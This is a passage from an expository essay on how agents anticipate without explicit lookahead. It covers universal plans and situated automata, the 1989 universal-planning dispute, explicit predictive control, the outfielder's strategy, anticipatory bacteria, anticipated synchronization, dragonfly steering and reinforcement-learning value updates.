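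The heating timer supports the defenders up to a point, since it deals with an absent event, the cold night, without representing it. But the person who set the timer did represent the night, and the timer will run even if tonight is mild. An agent can deal with an absent thing this way as long as the thing recurs on schedule. Toto, however, could be sent somewhere new, and it used its map to get there.

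## Universal plans: lookahead done in advance and stored as rules

Shakey's PLANEX program chose its actions by checking a list of conditions, but the list covered only the situations from which one particular plan could still succeed. When none of the conditions held, Shakey had to plan again. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed a *universal plan*, which gives an action for every situation the agent might be in. A planning program builds it before the agent starts work, using descriptions of what each action requires and changes. The agent then only has to sense its situation, look up the action and perform it.

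Schoppers's example was a robot that stacks blocks while a baby knocks them over and moves them. A fixed sequence of actions can fail as soon as the baby touches a block. *Automated plan synthesizer and plan execution method*, a patent that builds on this work, describes the problem as the worst case for predictive planning, because "there is nothing the baby cannot do to the robot". The plans in Schoppers's doctoral thesis, *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans* (1989), therefore prescribe a reaction to each situation that might occur and do not commit the robot to any one course of events.

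Building such a plan takes prediction all the same. Nilsson, in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* (1994), explains how a programmer can write a similar set of rules by working backward from the goal. His example is a robot that has to grab a bar:

1. If the robot is holding the bar, do nothing.
2. If it is at the bar's centre and facing the bar, grab.
3. If it is on the line through the bar's centre and facing the bar, move forward.
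4. If it is on that line but facing elsewhere, turn.
5. If it is facing a suitable part of that line, move forward.
6. Otherwise, turn.

The robot follows the first rule whose condition is true. Each action normally makes a condition higher in the list true, and the last rule covers every remaining case, so the robot ends up holding the bar if its sensors and motors work. Rule 3 mentions only where the robot is now, but the programmer had to foresee that moving forward from there would bring the robot to the bar to write it.

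### Circuits compiled from a designer's reasoning

Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling also removed reasoning from the running agent. They wanted robots that respond within a guaranteed time, which is hard for a program that derives facts from a database of logical formulae. Their 1986 paper *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties* defines a machine's knowledge by the correlation between its states and its environment, so the machine need not store formulae. In this approach, called *situated-automata theory*, a register carries the information that a condition holds if the condition holds whenever the register has its present value.

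A compiler called Ruler turns a designer's statements about the world into a circuit with this property. Wooldridge (1994), in *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, quotes an example of Kaelbling's. The designer states that it is raining whenever input bit 1 is on, that the ground is wet whenever it rains, and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. The designer then asks for an output bit that is on only if the ground is wet. If a second input reports sunshine, a circuit for this could be as simple as:

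wet now = rain now OR (wet a moment ago AND NOT sun now)

This takes three logic gates and one stored bit. The compiler did the reasoning about rain and puddles, and the circuit contains none of the statements the compiler used.

Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, give the general rule for updating such a circuit:

f(u, v) = R(S(M₁(u) ∩ M₂(v)))

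Here u is the new input and v is the old internal state. M₁ and M₂ give what u and v guarantee about the world, S gives what must then be true one moment later, and R picks the internal value that represents it. The compiler therefore has to predict one step ahead, and the circuit contains only the results. By the time the circuit enters its new state, the predicted moment has arrived, and the circuit uses the value as a description of the present.

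A second compiler, Gapps, produces the part of the agent that chooses actions. Kaelbling (1988), in *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications*, describes an agent that has to fetch a hammer and a saw from different rooms. Combining a program for fetching the hammer with one for fetching the saw will almost certainly fail, because no single movement suits both. The programmer can add a rule telling the agent to get the nearer tool first and keep hold of it while getting the other. The programmer has then worked out that the tools must be fetched one after the other, which a planner would have discovered by lookahead. The finished circuit gives an output on every cycle, however much thought went into the rules.

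Kaelbling accepted the lack of planning at run time because most of what any agent does is routine. She found Schoppers's approach interesting but thought his plans too large for practical use. Situated automata could also be too large. Rosenschein and Kaelbling acknowledge that a circuit may need exponentially many gates in the worst case, which would make its constant response time "merely academic".

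### Five cells and a gate

A small example lets us compare lookahead with a stored plan entry by entry. An agent in a row of five cells has to reach cell 5. At each step it can move one cell left or right, or wait. A gate between cells 2 and 3 blocks entry to cell 3 on alternate steps. The agent sees the gate and chooses an action, and then the gate opens or shuts before the action takes effect. If the agent walks into the shut gate, it stays where it is and loses an extra step.

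Suppose a lookahead agent is in cell 2 and the gate is open. It predicts that the gate will shut as it moves, so going now would use up two steps and leave it in cell 2 with the gate open again, and the whole journey would take six steps. If it waits one step, the gate will be shut and about to open, and the journey will take four. So it waits. Once the gate is shut, the agent predicts that the gate will open, and it walks through.

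An engineer could do these calculations for each cell and gate position and write down the answers. If the lookahead agent moves whenever moving and waiting are equally good, the table is:

| Cell | Gate open | Gate shut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go right | Go right |
| 2 | Wait | Go right |
| 3 | Go right | Go right |
| 4 | Go right | Go right |
| 5 | Wait | Wait |

An agent that looks up its actions in these ten entries behaves exactly like the lookahead agent. Its rule for cell 2, which is to walk toward a shut gate and stop in front of an open one, makes sense only because of what the gate will do next. The agent's behavior is therefore anticipatory, even though no part of the agent makes predictions.

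By Rosenschein and Kaelbling's definition, the reading "gate shut" carries information about the future, because a shut gate in this world is always open one step later. The engineer used the reading to predict that the gate would open, but the agent uses it only to find a row and column.

If the goal moves to cell 1, the lookahead agent needs only that one new fact, but all ten entries in the table become wrong and the engineer has to rebuild it. A table covering every possible goal would need 50 entries.

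The difference grows quickly with the number of gates. With 20 cells and ten gates that may each start open or shut, there are 20 × 2¹⁰ = 20,480 situations, so the table needs that many entries for each goal. A planner that starts from the present situation has at most 40 situations to examine, because all the gates change together and can only be as they are now or all reversed. The table has to cover every possible start because its maker does not know which one will occur.

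### Why behaviour cannot reveal lookahead

An engineer can replace any deterministic planner in this way if it has finitely many possible inputs and acts for a finite number of steps. The engineer runs the planner on every possible sequence of inputs up to that length and records what it does. With m possible inputs and T steps, the table has

m + m² + … + m^T

entries. An agent that looks up its history in this table passes every behavioural test that the planner passes within that horizon. Announcements of a new goal can be among the inputs, so a revaluation test counts only against tables whose makers left out the change in question. Behaviour alone therefore cannot show that an agent looks ahead.

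The philosopher Ned Block made the best-known argument of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagined a machine for holding typed conversations of limited length. Its programmers list every sensible conversation that fits within the limit. After each message, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Its replies would be sensible, but Block held that it would have no more intelligence than a toaster, because the intelligence in its replies is that of the programmers. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. The argument about lookahead is weaker in one way than the one about intelligence, and safer, because the gate table plainly does not compute a future state, and seeing this requires no intuition about what intelligence is.

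Block knew that nobody could build his machine. Because real agents have limited memory, their behaviour still gives some evidence of how they work. With 200 cells and a hundred gates, a complete table would need more than 10³² entries for each goal. An agent with a few megabytes of memory that acts correctly from randomly chosen starting positions must therefore be computing something rather than reading from a complete table.

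The agent need not compute the future, however. One short rule handles all hundred gates: move toward the goal, but wait if the next cell is behind an open gate. The rule gets the agent to the goal as quickly as full lookahead would, because an agent that reaches a gate early can wait there. It also works for any goal, since the goal is one of its inputs. Limited memory rules out the giant table but not compact rules like this one, and much of the argument over universal plans was about how often such rules exist.

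### The 1989 dispute

In the winter of 1989, *AI Magazine* published Ginsberg's attack on universal plans, *Universal Planning*, with two replies. Ginsberg argued that the table of rules must in general grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain, even if the time spent preparing it is ignored, so an agent has to do some inference when it acts.

His main argument is a count. Suppose the agent has n sensors that each read 0 or 1, every combination of readings can occur, and the readings are enough to determine what to do. There are then 2ⁿ situations. With a on-off outputs, there are

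(2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ)

possible universal plans. Now suppose a circuit of g logic gates has to represent the plan. Each gate has two inputs and can be of 16 types, and each gate input and each output of the circuit can connect to any of the g gates or n sensors. So there are at most

16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

different circuits. For there to be as many circuits as plans, g must grow roughly as fast as 2ⁿ. With a single output, the formula gives at least about 31,000 gates for a typical plan with twenty sensors, and about 20 million with thirty. Accepting slightly worse actions doesn't help much, since even the choice between acting and not acting needs a circuit of this order.

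Ginsberg's example was the problem of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks have more than 9! (362,880) possible arrangements. Nilsson had found a universal plan for this problem, but only by giving the agent special sensors, including one that detected how much of the word was already in place. Ginsberg found this unsurprising, because a sensor could in principle report "take action 1 now", which would make the plan trivial.

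Ginsberg also used the example of the baby to argue against Schoppers. A person whose first block keeps disappearing will eventually try something new, such as carrying both blocks at once or shutting the baby in the bathroom. The right choice depends on many details, including whose baby it is, and he saw no reason to expect a compact rule for it.

The count is correct, but it applies to arbitrary functions. Ginsberg noticed that the argument seemed to count against planners too, since a computer running a planner is also a collection of gates. He replied that people do solve such problems by "figuring out what to do", which he thought relied partly on the world being predictable.

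Chapman (1989) took up this reply in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, arguing that if the world is regular enough for planning to work, the same regularities can make a circuit small. Chapman added that the same count would imply that vision is impossible, because an arbitrary function of an image needs a circuit whose size is exponential in the number of pixels. Chapman was defending Pengi, a program that plays a video game. Agre and Chapman (1987) had presented it in *Pengi* as producing complicated, apparently planned activity without explicit models of the world.

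Chapman then wrote a program called Blockhead to solve the fruitcake problem. He says he wrote it in a day. Blockhead copies whichever stack of blocks is furthest to the right. A circuit of 152 gates makes its decisions, moving a few *visual markers*, or pointers to places in the image, and checking what is at each one. The program has little in common with Block's conversation machine, which philosophers also call Blockhead.

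To fetch a block with the letter "e", for instance, Blockhead puts one marker on such a block. It moves another marker up from there until it reaches empty space, then one step down onto the top block of the pile. If the two markers are on the same block, the "e" block is clear. Otherwise, Blockhead puts the top block on the table and repeats the process. It never represents the whole arrangement, because its actions don't depend on which blocks are in the way. Chapman ran it with 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10⁵⁶ ways, and reports that it acts correctly in all of them.

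This is a good answer to the claim that the fruitcake problem needs an enormous plan. The figure of 152 gates makes the program look simpler than it is, because it leaves out the visual system, which reads the blocks' positions directly from the simulation. But apart from reading letters, the marker operations would be useful in other tasks, unlike a sensor built to detect a half-finished "fruitcake".

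Like the short rule for the hundred gates, Blockhead can also take on a new goal, because it copies any stack put in front of it. Chapman built into the routine the knowledge that a block has to be clear before it can move, so the program doesn't need to predict what will happen if it pulls a block from the middle of a pile.

The markers also give Blockhead and Pengi a memory, so they can respond differently to identical sensor readings. Ginsberg had defined universal plans as functions from the present situation to an action, which excludes memory. Chapman denied that Pengi was reactive, and he was right under Wooldridge's formal definition, which allows no memory.

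Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, argued more modestly for using somewhat more space to reduce the average time needed to choose an action. A cache is a store of answers that a program keeps to avoid recomputing them. Storing reactions to classes of situations saves time in this way but takes more space, and Schoppers considered both extremes of this trade-off undesirable.

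In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, Schoppers (1994) later disputed the assumption that every combination of sensor readings can occur, and counted only the states the world can actually be in. Even then, a plan without variables grows almost as fast as the number of states, on average. Variables keep his universal plans smaller, because one rule about "the block on top" applies to whichever block that is. In a world of N blocks, which has about N^N states, these plans grow only as N³. Going from 10 blocks to 20 makes such a plan about eight times larger, while the number of states rises from 10¹⁰ to about 10²⁶.

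Ginsberg's conclusion was narrower than his subtitle, "An (Almost) Universally Bad Idea", suggests. He did not think it impractical to plan for all the reasonably likely contingencies, or even the vaguely likely ones. But he argued that an agent with such a plan must either replan when something unlikely happens or remain limited by what its designers foresaw. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) found some common ground by distinguishing plans that specify an action for every situation from plans that cover only some situations, mainly to store the results of earlier planning. His counting argument was never mainly about the second kind.

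### What is possible with little memory and little time

Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000), in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, point out that neither side had settled the question formally. They studied STRIPS-like planning problems and asked whether a universal plan could be both small and fast, meaning that its size and the time it takes per decision grow at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

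Speed and small size are each easy to achieve alone. A decision tree that tests each fact about the situation reaches the right action quickly but can be exponentially large. A small program can instead work out a shortest plan, perform the first step, and plan again from the resulting situation. This uses little memory but may take exponentially long to choose each action.

The plans have to be the shortest ones. Suppose the goal is to make p true, and one action would do it. A careless planner might produce plans that first reverse the truth value of q and then make p true. Each plan would work if the agent carried it out to the end, but an agent that replans after every step would keep reversing q and never make p true.

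A universal plan that always reaches the goal when the goal is reachable cannot in general be both small and fast. Jonsson and colleagues prove this assuming that the polynomial hierarchy, a family of classes of hard problems, does not collapse, as most complexity theorists believe. The result holds even for problems in which no action undoes anything and a short plan exists whenever the goal is reachable.

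This result supports Ginsberg's conclusion better than his own counting argument did, because it concerns real planning problems instead of arbitrary functions. It doesn't favor planners, though, since a small planner that has to answer quickly will also fail on some of these problems. Chapman and Schoppers are still right about domains like stacking blocks, where the task's structure allows a small, fast rule.

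The theorem also implies that an observer who knows an agent's memory size and speed can tell roughly how much of the work the agent does as it acts. An agent that solves these problems in general must either store a huge amount or sometimes take a long time. Knowing its size and speed doesn't settle whether the work it does while acting consists of predicting.

Jonsson and colleagues found a way around the limit in domains where the agent can reverse every action. The agent lists the states it could reach next and chooses one at random. Each choice is quick and needs little memory, and the agent will very probably reach the goal if it continues long enough, though that may take exponentially many steps. The agent predicts one step ahead but does not rank the results, so its predictions do not guide it toward the goal.

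### The same controller, online and stored

Control engineers make the same trade-off with numerical systems. *Model predictive control* works by lookahead. At each step, the controller uses a model to predict the results of possible input sequences, finds the sequence that minimizes an objective function, applies its first input, and repeats the process from the next measurement. This can be too slow for a fast process or a cheap chip.

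Alberto Bemporad, Manfred Morari, Vivek Dua and Efstratios Pistikopoulos showed in *The Explicit Linear Quadratic Regulator for Constrained Systems* (2002) how to do the optimisation in advance. For systems with a linear model, a quadratic cost, and linear limits on states and inputs, they proved that the best input is a continuous, piecewise linear function of the present state. An engineer can compute the pieces beforehand, so the controller only has to find which piece the state falls in and evaluate a simple formula.

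A one-step case shows how this comes about. Let x be the distance from a target and u a control input between −1 and 1, and let the next distance be x + u. The controller has to minimise

(x + u)² + u²

which penalises both the remaining distance and the effort. Without the limits, the minimum is at u = −x/2. With them, the solution has three pieces:

- If x is less than −2, u = 1.
- If x is from −2 to 2, u = −x/2.
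- If x is greater than 2, u = −1.

A controller that minimises the cost online and one that stores these three lines give the same input for every x. This result is stronger than the gate table because it covers infinitely many states with a finite rule. The number of pieces in such a rule can grow exponentially with the number of limits, so the method suits small systems best.

Like the gate table, the stored law is specific to one goal. If the penalty on effort triples, the best input near the target changes to −x/4, and the engineer has to recompute the pieces.

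The two controllers behave identically, although only one of them predicts. The labels "deliberative" and "reactive" describe where the optimisation happens.

### Where the search took place

Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* (2019) draws a useful distinction between two kinds of process. Selection generates options and assesses them before settling on one, as a search program does. A control process acts on the world as it goes along and cannot go back and try the other options. A thermostat, for example, controls a room's temperature without searching through possible temperatures.

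Selection and control can occur inside each other. The lookahead agent in the row of cells controls its position by running a small selection process at every step. The table agent only controls, but a selection process produced its table. Schoppers's planner did the selection for a universal plan, and the programmer did it mentally for the hammer and saw. An agent can also do some of the selection while idle, as learning programs do when they use simulation to improve stored values before using them.

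Where the search took place matters when the world changes in a way nobody planned for. If the gate sticks open, the table agent arrives in cell 2, finds the gate open and waits. It will stay there until someone recalculates its table, because the table was calculated on the assumption that an open gate is about to shut.

The lookahead agent can redo it on the spot, but only if it learns that the gate has stopped moving. If nothing corrects its model, it will predict at every step that the gate is about to shut and wait at the open gate as long as the table agent does.

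## Ball catchers and bacteria: prediction without inference

The engineer who wrote the gate table looked ahead, rather than the agent that used it. Some animals, bacteria and physical systems are also ready for what comes next, although no designer predicted it for them. They may be the examples that Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic don't give when they remark that prediction need not involve inference, though it is doubtful that all of them involve prediction.

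### Keeping the ball rising steadily

Suppose a batter hits a ball straight toward a fielder, and ignore air drag. The ball starts at eye height with upward speed u and horizontal speed v. After time t, its height above eye level is

y = ut − gt²/2

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The ball returns to eye level at time T = 2u/g. Substituting u = gT/2 gives

y = gt(T − t)/2

For someone standing where the ball will come down, its horizontal distance at time t is v(T − t). The tangent of its elevation angle is the height divided by this distance:

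tan α = [gt(T − t)/2] ÷ [v(T − t)] = gt/(2v)

The factor T − t cancels, so the tangent rises at a constant rate. From anywhere else, it doesn't. For a ball that travels at 15 metres per second horizontally and stays up for four seconds, the tangents are:

| Where the fielder stands | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m too close to the batter | 0.42 | 0.98 | 2.94 |
| At the landing place | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
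| 10 m too far back | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

If the tangent of the ball's elevation angle rises faster and faster, the ball will go over the fielder's head, so the fielder can run back. If the rise slows down, the ball will drop in front, so the fielder can run forward. Researchers call this strategy *optical acceleration cancellation*, and *Paradoxical popups* (2008) traces it to Seville Chapman (not the Chapman who wrote Blockhead).

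If a running fielder keeps the tangent rising at a constant rate c, the horizontal distance to the ball is y/(ct) = g(T − t)/(2c), which reaches zero when the ball comes down. The fielder who starts 10 metres too far back can do this by running forward at a steady 2.5 metres per second, which makes the tangent rise by 0.28 every second. The fielder doesn't need to know the landing place, the flight time, the ball's speed or the strength of gravity.

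People do seem to run like this. *Base on balls for the Chapman strategy* cites several studies in which catchers adjusted their speed so that the ball's optical acceleration stayed close to zero. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* stresses that the fielder only moves in a particular way relative to the ball's current motion, without predicting where the ball will be.

The rival account is that fielders do predict. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* describes a strong version, in which a player such as Willie Mays looks at the ball, works out where it will land, runs there at full speed and waits. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, propose that the fielder keeps updating a prediction, using the ball's apparent size and motion and knowledge of its real size and of gravity.

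Under normal gravity the two accounts predict almost the same running paths, so Aguado and López-Moliner had participants in virtual reality chase balls launched from 40 metres away under gravity that was normal, 10% stronger or 10% weaker. Chapman's rule works under any constant gravity, because g affects only how fast the tangent rises. Someone who predicts with the wrong value of g will misjudge the flight.

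The predictive model fitted the data from 11 participants better. Under stronger gravity, the participants' forward paths curved more, while those of a simulated fielder following a version of Chapman's rule curved less. Giving the simulated fielder extra adjustable parameters did not remove the mismatch. The best fit assumed that people used a blend of about 19% Earth's gravity and 81% simulated gravity.

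This is good evidence that the participants used some knowledge of gravity, but their task was unlike an outfielder's. The ball landed only three metres from where they started, it vanished for the last tenth of its flight, and they got no feedback on how well they had done. *Paradoxical popups* provides evidence for the other side, also from mistakes. Heavy backspin can make a high pop-up follow a looping path. A fielder using Chapman's rule would run first one way and then the other under such a ball, and professional infielders do move back and forth in this way.

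Fielders may well use both methods. *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* (Postma, Smith and colleagues, 2017) found that people do not use optical acceleration cancellation to judge whether they can reach a ball, so the decision to start running probably depends on something else. The rule may also result from the kind of calculation it spares fielders. *Computational elements of natural vision* describes a model that treats catching as an optimal control problem and gets rules like Chapman's as solutions.

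### Bacteria and the order of events in the gut

When the bacterium *Escherichia coli* enters a mammal's mouth, its surroundings warm to 37 °C immediately, but oxygen runs low only later, as the cell moves into the gut. In *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008) tested whether warmth alone makes the cells prepare for low oxygen. They grew *E. coli* in vessels that let them control temperature and oxygen separately, and measured gene activity across the genome after each kind of change.

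The bacteria's response to warming resembled their response to losing oxygen, with a correlation of 0.39. Responses to ultraviolet light and osmotic stress had correlations of only −0.06 and 0.11 with the low-oxygen response, so the resemblance was not due to a general stress response. The warmed cells turned down their genes for respiring with oxygen while oxygen was still plentiful, which seems counterproductive unless the oxygen is about to run out.

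To test whether the cell's chemistry forces the two responses to go together, Tagkopoulos and colleagues bred the bacteria in a reversed environment, where oxygen rose 40 minutes after the temperature rose and fell 40 minutes after it fell. In fewer than a hundred generations, growth in the warm, oxygen-rich phase sped up by more than 50%. Sixteen minutes after warming, the correlation between the two responses was 0.53 in the original strain and 0.19 in the evolved one. After 44 minutes, the correlations were 0.39 and 0.06.

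The link is therefore not chemically necessary, but this doesn't show that it is a forecast. Loss of oxygen also switched on the cells' heat-shock genes, even though in nature warmth comes before the loss of oxygen. Tagkopoulos and colleagues suggest that the cells may partly be using each signal to confirm the other. If so, the link concerns where the cell is now.

*Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms* (Mitchell, Romano and colleagues, 2009) reports a one-way link between the responses of *E. coli* to two sugars. The bacterium meets lactose early in the gut and maltose about three hours later. Lactose partly switched on the genes for using maltose, but maltose did not switch on the genes for using lactose. Cells that had already met lactose also did better when they were moved to maltose. When the researchers grew the bacteria for several months on lactose that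 was never followed by maltose, both the response and its advantage weakened.

Later work created such a link where none had existed. In *Experimental Evolution of Anticipatory Regulation in Escherichia coli* (2022), Mahilkar, Venkataraman and colleagues alternated the sugar rhamnose with the toxic chemical paraquat every 12 hours for about 850 generations. The evolved bacteria grew better in paraquat if they had just been in rhamnose, but bacteria that evolved with only one of the two substances did not.

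The order of events doesn't always produce a link, however. Rai, Kim and Tagkopoulos (2022), in *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*, used the positions of seven nutrients in the gut to predict which links should exist, and found 67% of them. In one exception, galactose comes before maltose but turns the maltose genes down. Mutants with the expected response were 12–20% less fit, apparently because making the maltose enzymes early used too many resources. That explanation is reasonable, but Rai and colleagues found it only after the prediction had failed.

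A cell that meets lactose prepares for maltose without inferring that maltose is coming. Its regulatory network connects lactose to the maltose genes, and selection has kept the connection. The cell doesn't seem to contain a prediction it could use for anything else, since the link goes straight from the signal to the preparation. The cell also fails the revaluation test. In the lactose-only experiment, each cell kept preparing for maltose that never came, and only its distant descendants stopped.

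Chemical networks can do more than link one signal to one response. Tagkopoulos and colleagues also evolved simulated cells in a world where food appeared shortly after either of two signals, but not after both together. In the best network, one signal triggered production of a protein but blocked its activation. When the signal stopped, the block wore off, and the active protein appeared just as the food did. The two signals together cancelled the response. The network encoded the delay and combined two pieces of evidence by reacting to each signal as it came and went.

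### A copy that runs ahead

In 2000 Henning Voss described a way to make one system run ahead of another. Suppose the original follows the law x′ = f(x), where x′ is its rate of change. The copy follows the same law plus a correction:

y′(t) = f(y(t)) + K(x(t) − y(t − τ))

The correction depends on the difference between the original's present state and the copy's state a time τ ago, and K sets how strongly the copy responds to that difference. If the copy is exactly τ ahead, y(t − τ) equals x(t), so the correction is zero and the copy keeps following the original's law from a later point on the same path.

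The correction also tends to bring the copy to that point. Suppose the original moves steadily at one metre per second, τ is two seconds, and the copy starts level with the original. The copy's position two seconds ago was two metres behind the original's present position, so the correction speeds the copy up until it is two metres ahead.

The effect is more surprising in chaotic systems, where tiny differences grow so quickly that long-range forecasts fail. *Anticipated synchronization in coupled complex Ginzburg-Landau systems* (2014) cites experiments that produced it in lasers and electronic circuits. It works only within limits, though, because the correction relies on old information. Let e(t) = y(t) − x(t + τ) be the copy's error, and suppose that small errors would grow at a constant rate a without the correction. Then

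e′(t) = ae(t) − Ke(t − τ)

For a of zero or more, the error dies away only if K is greater than a and

τ < arccos(a/K) / √(K² − a²)

If K is too small, errors grow faster than the correction removes them. If K is too large for the delay, the copy keeps correcting past the right place and swings more and more widely. With a = 0.5 per second and K = 1 per second, the copy can run at most 1.2 seconds ahead. With K = 3, the limit falls to about half a second. For any K, the lead must be less than 1/a, which is two seconds here. In a real chaotic system the growth rate varies, so the formula is only a guide.

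The copy's state matches one the original has yet to reach, though the copy infers nothing and, unlike an ordinary simulation, doesn't run faster than the original. Whether that makes it a prediction depends on what uses it. *Anticipated synchronization in coupled complex Ginzburg-Landau systems* describes controllers that act on the copy's state to prevent unwanted pulses in the original, so they use it as a forecast. Without such a controller, the copy is just a second system whose state is ahead of the original's. The copy's state also can't reflect outside disturbances in advance. If someone knocks the original off course, the copy will have continued along the old path and will have to resynchronize.

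### How a dragonfly keeps its prey in view

A hunting dragonfly has to keep the image of its prey on the sharpest part of its eye while its body turns. Mischiati, Lin and colleagues point out in *Active head control and its role in steering during dragonfly interception flights* that both the prey's movement and the dragonfly's make this image drift across the eye. If the dragonfly corrected the drift only after seeing it, the correction would always be late, because signals take time to get from the eye to the muscles.

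In "Internal models direct dragonfly interception steering", published in *Nature*, Mischiati and colleagues tracked the positions and angles of dragonflies' heads and bodies during hunting flights. They found that the head's rotations were predictive, cancelling the drift that the dragonfly's own turns and the prey's steady movement would otherwise cause. They concluded that the dragonfly uses a *forward model* to predict how its body will move in response to a command, an *inverse model* to find the command needed for a desired movement, and a model of the prey's motion. The University of Maryland's *Alumnus Matteo Mischiati is lead author of sensorimotor control study in Nature* describes this as a combination of predictive and reactive control.

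The flight path alone could not have established this. According to *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies*, dragonflies' paths fit several guidance rules about equally well, including one that keeps the prey's image at a fixed place on the eye. *Interception by two predatory fly species* (Fabian, Sumner and colleagues, 2018) found that a simple feedback controller explains how robber flies and killer flies intercept their prey. An insect can therefore intercept its prey without predicting the prey's path, much as a fielder can catch a ball.

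Even the dragonfly's overall strategy looks like a set of rules. *Heuristic Rules Underlying Dragonfly Prey Selection And Interception* (Lin and Leonardo, 2017) describes it as keeping the prey directly overhead, the body lined up with the prey's direction of flight, and the head pointed at the prey. The predictions help the insect follow these rules. Nothing in these studies suggests that it compares routes before choosing one, so it has prediction without lookahead.

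A dragonfly would be predicting its turns even if a fixed nerve connection moved its head left whenever its body was about to turn right. The connection would have to carry the direction and size of a turn that had not happened yet, and the dragonfly would use that signal to correct for the turn. This would not amount to an inference of several steps. A sceptic could still say that "internal model" is too grand a name for such a connection, and the evidence comes from the timing of movements rather than from recordings of a forecast in the brain.

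### What counts as anticipation

In *Anticipatory Systems*, the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen (2012) tried to say what all such cases have in common. In the strict sense, a system is anticipatory if how it changes now depends on the future, but that would put the cause after the effect. Rosen instead calls a system anticipatory if it contains a predictive model of itself or its environment, even a poor one, and uses the model's predictions to control what it does now.

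Rosen defined models broadly. One of his examples is forward activation, in which a substance at the start of a chain of chemical reactions activates an enzyme needed further along. By that standard, the link from lactose to the maltose genes is also a model, because maltose follows lactose.

Martin Butz, Olivier Sigaud and Pierre Gérard instead sort systems by what their predictions do. Besides implicit anticipation, where the foresight is only in the design, and payoff anticipation, they distinguish *sensory* anticipation, in which predictions help a system perceive, and *state* anticipation, in which predicted states directly affect what it does. The two schemes sort the cases as follows:

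| Case | Anticipatory by Rosen's definition? | Type of anticipation |
|---|---|---|
| Fielder using Chapman's rule | No | Implicit |
| *E. coli* meeting lactose | Yes, if one regulatory link can be a model | Implicit |
| Copy that runs ahead | Only if something acts on its state | State, if a controller uses it |
| Dragonfly | Yes | Sensory in steadying its gaze, state in steering |

The obvious objection is that the fielder, the bacterium and the copy do not predict anything and merely fit a regular world, in which balls usually follow near-parabolas, maltose usually follows lactose, and the original usually obeys its law. Exceptions such as backspin, lactose without maltose, or an outside disturbance to the original show that none of the three was tracking what would happen next.

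Nigel Stepp and Michael Turvey reply in *On Strong Anticipation* (2010) that anticipation doesn't require a model. They call anticipation through an internal model "weak" and anticipation that arises from the laws connecting a system with its surroundings "strong". Rovatsos, in *Anticipatory Artificial Intelligence*, uses the same terms for implicit and model-based anticipation. Stepp and Turvey argue that positing a model only postpones the explanation, because we then have to explain how the model stays synchronized with the world. Their main example is Voss's copy, which gets ahead of the original by staying coupled to it.

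They are right that depending on regularity doesn't disqualify a system. The dragonfly's predictions also fail when the prey swerves, and any prediction relies on something staying the same. Chapman's rule even works after a change in gravity that would mislead a fielder who predicted with the old value. But Voss's copy is an awkward example of anticipation without a model, because it includes f, the law that the original follows. One could equally call it a model that stays synchronized with the original in an unusual way.

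The objection still holds for prediction, as distinct from anticipation, because Chapman's rule doesn't produce a forecast that the fielder could use for anything else. A fielder who knew only how to keep the ball rising steadily in view could catch it, but couldn't tell a teammate where it would land.

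## Rats, people and the Dyna program: evaluation with and without inference

Chapman's rule gives a fielder one thing to do and does not rank alternatives. To choose between actions, an animal or program needs a way to tell which is better. It can store a score for each action, based on the rewards that followed that action in the past, or it can work out a score when it needs to choose, by predicting what the action will lead to and judging how good that would be.

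In *reinforcement learning*, the study of learning from reward by trial and error, a *model-free* learner stores values or actions directly, while a *model-based* learner builds a world model and computes its choices from it. *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning* (Collins and Cockburn, 2020) gives the example of a student who goes to the campus cafeteria for a dull lunch and finds a stand there with delicious samples from a new café. The next day, a model-free learner goes back to the cafeteria because going there turned out well, but a model-based learner uses its map of the campus to get to the café.

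### How a stored value comes about

The standard rule for learning a stored value is *temporal-difference learning*:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the stored value of situation s, r is the reward the agent gets on leaving it, and s′ is the next situation. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the value, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a rat stands at the entrance of a maze, which has a stored value of 2. It walks to a junction with a stored value of 5 and finds no food on the way. If α is 0.2 and γ is 0.9, the new value of the entrance is

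2 + 0.2 × [0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2] = 2.5

The value rises even though the rat has eaten nothing, because the entrance led somewhere promising. Over many runs, the value of the food spreads back from the place where the rat eats to the places before it. The quantity in brackets is the *reward prediction error*. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, traces the idea that dopamine signals this error in the brain to 1997 work by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues.

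The 2.5 is a prediction of reward, the kind that Butz and colleagues call payoff anticipation. The rat needs no inference to use it, because it only has to read the number. The rule used the junction's value during learning but kept no record of the junction.

Values of situations aren't enough to choose by, however. A rat at the junction would also have to know which situation lies to the left and which to the right, and that knowledge is a world model. Model-free programs avoid the problem by storing a value Q(s, a) for each action in each situation and updating it in much the same way. They then choose by comparing stored numbers. A model-based program instead computes

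Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

where R is the expected reward, P is the probability that the action leads to s′, and the maximum is over the actions available there. To get the values on the right, the program has to apply the formula again to each s′, and so on into the future. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of steps, so this can take a lot of computation.

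### Rats that learn to dislike their food

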